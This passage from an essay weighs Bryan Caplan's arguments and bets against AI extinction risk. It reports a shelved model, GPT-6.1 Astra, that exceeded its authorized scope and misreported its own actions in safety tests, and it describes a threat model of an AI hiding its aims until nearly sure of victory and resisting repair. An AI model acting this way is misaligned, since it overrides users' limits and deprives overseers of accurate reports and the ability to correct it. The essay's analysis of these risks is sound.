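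The comparison with animals also supports Caplan less than he supposed. Breeders select for traits they like without understanding how those traits arise, and they often get other traits they didn't intend. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Companies that train AI similarly reward the behavior they want, and the training produces a system whose inner workings they only partly understand.

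Caplan developed the argument in *AGI Will Be Just Like Subservience Except*, a Bet On It post about a film in which a household robot, Alice, starts murdering people. The post probably dates from spring 2025, since readers' comments mention new tariffs and bets on AI 2027, a forecast published that April. Caplan thought the film's background was basically right. In it, millions of robots build skyscrapers, care for children and perform surgery without trouble. He argued that they obey because their makers design them to, and that makers do this because nearly all customers want obedient robots. He wrote that AIs may break down in unfamiliar situations, but "they won't acquire independent desires that aggravate their human owners".

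Caplan's best point is about the robot Alice, who goes wrong after her owner tells her to forget a film and his wife gives her some careless advice. He argues that if so little could start a rampage, rampages would happen all the time. Makers would see small failures early and have every reason to fix them. He also expects firms to be cautious because they fear bad publicity, and regulators to "embrace extreme safetyism". He usually considers that kind of regulation a drawback, but here it is part of why he expects robots to be safe.

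One of the two main objections from readers of the post was that making an AI "designed to obey" is harder than it sounds, because training an AI may be more like teaching values to a child than instructing a servant. Children absorb their society's values, but some grow up with badly distorted versions of them. The reader who raised this objection still doubted, for Hanson's reasons, that one badly aligned AI could take over the world.

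The other objection was that customers want capability as well as obedience. A chief executive who fears falling behind competitors may hire a brilliant, headstrong manager over a dull, compliant one, and may later lose the company to that manager. Developers know how to make AI more capable, with larger models and more data, but they have made less obvious progress on obedience. The reader complained that the AI assistants he writes code with often do more than he asks.

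Customers also have little reason to pay for other people's safety. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so removing that risk is worth about $10 to any one customer and $80 billion to the world. A customer who cared only about his own safety would accept the risk for $11 worth of extra convenience. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality, and it is a standard reason markets can fail to give people what they want.

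Yudkowsky had anticipated the commercial argument in 2016. He wrote that ordinary incentives keep today's robotic cars from running people over, but don't force anyone to solve the harder problem of controlling a system much smarter than its makers. He compared that problem to sending a probe to Neptune, where engineers can fix a fault by radio only if the fault hasn't broken the antenna. Similarly, a superhuman AI with a fault in its error-correction could stop its makers from repairing it.

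Caplan answered "Agree" to the second statement, which includes the claim that a paperclip maximizer would give no sign of its real aims until it was nearly sure of victory. If that is true, years without a rampage would be weak evidence that such an AI was safe.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI had to choose between capability and obedience. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The model could carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

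OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its users had authorized, and the other whether it reported its own actions properly.

Caplan would have predicted that OpenAI would give up the launch, since few businesses want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done. The faults were also far from murderous, and OpenAI found them before the public did, as his argument about Alice implies it should.

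But nobody had asked for this behavior. OpenAI was trying to build what its customers wanted, and its new model was more capable than the last one but less obedient in two respects. In 2017, a commenter on Sumner's post had suggested that engineers could keep AI safe by letting it take only actions on an approved list. Astra's trouble staying within its authorized scope suggests that a model free to do complex work may exceed such limits unless something outside the model enforces them.

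The two evaluations don't show that Astra had acquired desires of its own, so Caplan could call these faults breakdowns, which he allows for. The faults still weaken his reason for expecting obedience, because OpenAI wanted an obedient model and didn't get one. The case supports his view that firms have good reason to hold back products that misbehave, but his confidence about extinction depends on that remaining true as models improve. OpenAI held Astra back in September because testing revealed its faults and the company was willing to lose a launch. A more capable model might hide its faults, and a company further behind its rivals might release the model anyway.

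## Base rates, bets and the charge of dismissal without argument

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) wrote that he would "scoff at the prospect of AI-driven human extinction" and added "Bah!" in brackets, which links to his essay defending answering people this way.

Critics, many of them his own readers, complain that Caplan only scoffs. One reader summarized his Bet On It post about the robot Alice as claiming that AI won't kill us because we don't want it to, and called this "confused and incoherent". Another thought it "complete hubris" to treat misaligned AI as impossible when someone as smart as the blogger Scott Alexander takes it seriously.

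Caplan half-conceded the point at the end of *AGI Will Be Just Like Subservience Except*. He expected worried friends to reply that the real apocalypse would be subtler than the one in the film. He wrote that since he lacked "any new argument to calm their fears", he would simply repeat his offer to bet.

The charge that Caplan dismisses AI risk without argument is false if it means he never argued. In 2016 he rejected two of Yudkowsky's four statements, and he thinks customers will insist on obedient machines. The charge is fairer as a complaint about what he does once critics have answered him.

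### The philosophy of "Bah"

In *The Philosophy of Bah*, on Bet On It, Caplan recalls that demands for proof almost paralyzed him as a philosophy student, because he could not prove that the external world exists or that his memories are real. The philosopher Michael Huemer cured him by pointing out that a proof leads from more obvious claims to less obvious ones, so the most obvious claims can't be proved and don't need to be. Caplan uses "Bah!" as shorthand for this point.

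A person can also know that an argument has a false premise without knowing which one it is. If the argument is valid and its conclusion is plainly false, at least one premise must be false. Caplan imagines a murder trial in which a witness saw the accused kill the victim with an ax, and the defense lawyer asks only whether the witness might have been dreaming. The jurors can convict without first studying the philosophy of dreams.

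Caplan then applies the method to miracles, following the philosopher David Hume, who asked whether it was more likely that a dead man had come back to life or that the person reporting it was deceived or lying. He extends this reasoning to "secular miracles, like alien visitation or AI annihilation", which he grants are less absurd than the supernatural kind. But he would still respond like Doubting Thomas, who refused to believe in the resurrection until he had put his finger into the wounds. He admits that people can abuse "Bah", for example by saying it to evidence that minimum wages destroy jobs.

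Caplan has long defended dismissing flawed arguments. The economist Tyler Cowen once urged bloggers to downgrade such arguments instead of throwing them out. Caplan replied, in Econlib's *The Discipline of Dismissal*, that people tend to believe whatever they hear unless they make an effort to question it, so they accumulate bad ideas.

Scott Alexander agrees with part of this. In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), he says he has never heard a coherent argument against the claim that we may be living in a computer simulation, yet he commends smart people for not taking it seriously. Someone who acted on every argument he couldn't refute would do a lot of foolish things.

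In probability theory, hearing an argument is evidence for its conclusion only to the extent that you would be less likely to hear it if the conclusion were false. Suppose you had a 90% chance of hearing a persuasive case for AI doom if doom were coming, and an 80% chance if it weren't, because clever people will speculate either way. Hearing one should then multiply your odds of doom by only 90/80, or 1.125. Caplan can therefore hear many such arguments, find no flaw in them, and reasonably keep his estimate close to where it was.

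This defense works much better for arguments than for measurements. METR's finding that AI is speeding up AI research would have been much less likely if the technology had stalled.

The larger problem with answering "Bah" is that it works only when the answer is obvious. Everyone in Caplan's courtroom believes the witness was awake, but people disagree about the risk from AI. One reader of Bet On It objected that "secular miracle" conflicts with how the median AI researcher and the heads of the leading AI companies describe that risk. Another wrote that extinction by AI would break no law of physics, so people have to look at the evidence. This reader added that Caplan's method would have allowed people to dismiss the idea that humans descend from apes.

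Hanson raised the same problem in a dispute unrelated to AI. Caplan had written that his *prior*, his estimate before he looks at the evidence, was special ("laugh if you must!"). In *Caplan Gums Bullet*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked how Caplan could tell whether his own prior was good and Hanson's bad, or the reverse. Calling something obvious doesn't help answer that question, since both men could do it.

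A third reader thought Caplan should just say he doesn't know, and gave the example of a man in a hardware store in Des Moines who supposedly shoots three-pointers better than most NBA players. But this example favors Caplan. Hardly any hardware clerks can outshoot professionals, so a sensible person who knew nothing else would bet heavily against the claim.

### Why this nightmare?

Caplan made the equivalent case about disasters in the March 2016 Econlib post that began his exchange with Yudkowsky. He listed five forces that had brought great benefits so far: industrialization, population growth, computers, nuclear physics and immigration. A morbid person can imagine any of them ending in disaster. Caplan thought that most people pick a few of these disasters to worry about on ideological grounds and find the rest silly, so he challenged the "selectively morbid" to justify their choice.

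He proposed three steps for estimating the chance of disaster:

1. Start from the base rate. True disasters must be extremely rare, he argued, or humanity would be back in the Stone Age or extinct.
2. See how long the good run has lasted. Centuries of success deserve heavy weight.
3. See how long people have been predicting doom from this source. A fear that dates from 1750 and has never come true suggests that people are prone to paranoia about the subject. A fear that began ten years ago deserves more attention.

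The third step supports Caplan's case. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots wipe out humanity, so people feared thinking machines long before any existed.

The second step doesn't help Caplan. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the world has had about four years of experience with widely used AI of this kind. If such AI carried a 10% risk of catastrophe every year, there would still be a 66% chance of four years without one (0.9⁴). Even the eighty years without nuclear war since Hiroshima are weak evidence against a 1% yearly risk, because at that risk there would be a 45% chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long.

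As for the first step, Caplan had written that humanity could hardly have "gotten lucky a million times in a row". The commenter Koenfucius replied that nobody could have destroyed the world until about ten generations ago, so almost all of those million times involved no luck. A reader of Bet On It made the related point that anyone who counts how often the world has ended will get zero, however dangerous the world is.

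Caplan could answer that smaller disasters leave survivors to record them, and that people can learn from how rare the very large ones are. This answer works well for war and disease, but less well for the AI Yudkowsky described, which would behave well until it was nearly certain to win.

Yudkowsky's reply, which Caplan reprinted, accepted that technology has been good for a long time. But he argued that if telescopes showed a giant asteroid heading for Earth, nobody would expect the long rise in living standards to deflect it. He called the rise a surface generalization and gravity a deep one, and said the deep one takes precedence when they conflict. People likewise expect carbon dioxide to push temperatures above any their local thermometers have recorded, because they know how the gas behaves. He added that human brains have done everything so far, so the past may be a poor guide to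 a world where other minds do much of the work.

This was also his answer to the question about selective morbidity. He had a causal model of AI in which destruction was the default outcome, but he had no such model of immigration and would have to learn something very surprising about it before he expected it to end the world.

The asteroid comparison makes the case look stronger than it is. Physicists have tested the law of gravity for centuries, while nobody has tested a theory of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky granted that for many people the laws governing such AI "won't feel that crisp and shouldn't feel that crisp".

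However, a model that is probably wrong can still raise the estimated risk far above the base rate. Suppose a person gives Yudkowsky's model a 5% chance of being right, and thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out if it is right. If the model is wrong, the person uses a base rate of one in ten million. The total risk of extinction is then 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.0000001, or about 2.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the model.

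To get back down to one in ten million, the person would have to be almost certain that the model is wrong. The failure of all past prophecies of doom is some reason to think so. But a thousand failures would suggest roughly a one in a thousand chance that the next prophecy comes true, which is still ten thousand times higher than one in ten million.

On immigration, Caplan also trusts a mechanism over the record, relying on his explanation of why migrants produce more in rich countries. As the commenter Brian Holtz pointed out under the 2016 post, open borders would be a "massive discontinuity", so the good results of immigration so far can't show that the policy would work.

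### How his forecasts about AI have done

In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT earned a D on his labor economics midterm, Caplan used a base rate to make a testable forecast. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and wrote that the enthusiasm for AI looked like "mass hysteria".

Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, bet against Caplan. By January 30, 2029, Caplan is to give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade the answers as he would a student's. The AI gets one attempt at each midterm, and Barnett wins if it earns an A on at least five of the six. Each man staked $500, and Barnett paid in advance. Barnett can appeal to another economist if he thinks a grade is unfair.

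Three months later, GPT-4 took the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, which was an A and equal to the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He had expected a C that year and a B in three years.

Caplan (2023) explained in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that he tried GPT-4 on his latest midterm because he thought it might have done well on the first exam by luck, or because that exam was in its training data. It scored 74 out of 90, where 50 was enough for an A. Before giving the results, Caplan quoted the story of Doubting Thomas, who asked to touch Jesus's wounds and believed once he had.

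In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett wrote that he had also given the first exam an A, but was not yet sure that the model could do as well on five out of six. Caplan did not concede the bet, because he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

When Caplan announced the bet, a reader had warned him that someone who always applies a 95% base rate will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore. Another reader, on Bet On It, treated the 95% as odds of 19 to 1 and argued that AI's progress was already more than enough evidence to overcome those odds.

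Caplan had also been too cautious about self-driving cars in 2016. His largest forecast about the pace of AI is a bet, still open, with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if in any year up to the end of 2044 the world economy is at least four times its 2024 size, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Caplan only if he puts the chance that either happens below one in six.

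The economy would have to grow about 7.2% a year to quadruple in twenty years, and at 3% a year it would not double. Caplan could win this bet even if AI passed every exam he sets. He is also the judge, a role he called humbling.

Caplan's surprise should have raised his estimate of the risk of extinction, though none of this shows that he is wrong about it. Suppose that in 2022 he had given AI a 5% chance of living up to its promise, and a 1% chance of killing everyone if it did. His estimate of the extinction risk would have been 0.05%. Once he became sure that AI would live up to its promise, his estimate would, by the same reasoning, have risen twentyfold to 1%. In April 2026 Caplan remarked that fast progress ought to make pessimists more confident of winning, but he did not say that it had changed his own estimate.

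### Betting on the end of the world

A pessimist who wins a bet on human extinction won't be alive to collect, so Caplan pays first. The pessimist can spend the money in the meantime and repays Caplan a larger sum if the world survives.

In January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Under the terms Caplan published, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still walking about on the Earth's surface. Caplan would therefore win even if a disaster killed nine people in ten or AI helped sustain a dictatorship.

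Yudkowsky warned in the comments that the bet did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance". He had just lost bets of several thousand dollars each on a Go match and the 2016 election. Caplan kept winning his bets, and Yudkowsky hoped to use that streak to benefit humanity.

Nobody else took the offer until April 2026, when Greg Colbourn accepted $250 against $500, again adjusted for inflation and due on January 1, 2030. Colbourn is a more committed pessimist. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* records an earlier, larger bet of the same kind, for which he said AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom.

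If humanity survives and both men pay, Caplan doubles his money in real terms on each bet. That is a return of about 5.5% a year over the 13 years of the first bet and about 20.6% a year over the 3.7 years of the second.

How likely must doom be for the pessimist to break even? Suppose he could otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation:

- Yudkowsky's $100 would grow to about $189 by 2030. He repays $200 only if the world survives, so he breaks even when the chance of survival multiplied by $200 equals $189. That chance is about 94%, which puts the chance of doom at about 6%.
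- Colbourn's $250 would grow to about $299. He breaks even when the chance of survival multiplied by $500 equals $299. That chance is about 60%, which puts the chance of doom at about 40%.

The 5% is called the *discount rate*, and the answer depends heavily on it, particularly in the longer bet:

| Real discount rate | Break-even chance of doom, Yudkowsky | Break-even chance of doom, Colbourn |
|---|---|---|
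| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | None needed | 29% |

At 10%, Yudkowsky comes out ahead even if the world is certain to survive, because he has borrowed cheaply. Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

The bets also reveal little about how confident Caplan is. Someone who could earn 5% elsewhere and trusted Colbourn to pay would profit from the 2026 bet on average even if he put the chance of doom at 39%. Caplan's estimate is far lower, but the bet doesn't show that. Effective altruists also can't use the bet to judge whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in ten million, which makes an enormous difference to which causes they should prioritize.

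Caplan finds the pessimists' behavior more revealing. He says that if they took their view seriously, they would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the last years, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so.

This is a reasonable challenge to someone who thinks doom before 2030 is more likely than not, but it has little force against most of the people Caplan is arguing with. In 2023, Wiblin estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would go very badly within 40 years. If that chance were exactly 10%, all of it extinction, and spread evenly over the 40 years, the chance of extinction between Colbourn's bet and 2030 would be about 1%. Someone with that estimate who borrowed heavily would have about a 99% chance of still being in debt in 2030. People could also sincerely fear nuclear war in 1962 without running up debts.

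The arithmetic also overstates how much extra money is worth to a pessimist. He may have savings to spend first, and he may care more about preventing the disaster than about enjoying himself beforehand. An extra $250 won't do much for either purpose.

Caplan needs some assurance that the pessimist will still have the money in 2030. A commenter called Sam noted that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower might depend on how firmly he believed the world would end. Requiring collateral would protect Caplan but ruin the bet for the pessimist. If Colbourn had to lock away $500 until 2030, he would have $250 less to spend in the meantime instead of $250 more. The bets work because the sums are small and the men trust each other, but this also makes them weak tests of what anyone believes.

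Caplan will probably win both bets on January 1, 2030. His wins would be very weak evidence against a pessimist who gave doom by then a 5% chance, because that pessimist also thought survival was 95% likely. Suppose an observer today finds that pessimist and a skeptic who rules out doom by 2030 equally credible. If the world survives, the observer should raise the probability of the skeptic's view from 50% to 51%. If the pessimist had instead put the chance of doom at 40%, the figure Colbourn needs to break even, the observer should raise it to about 63%.
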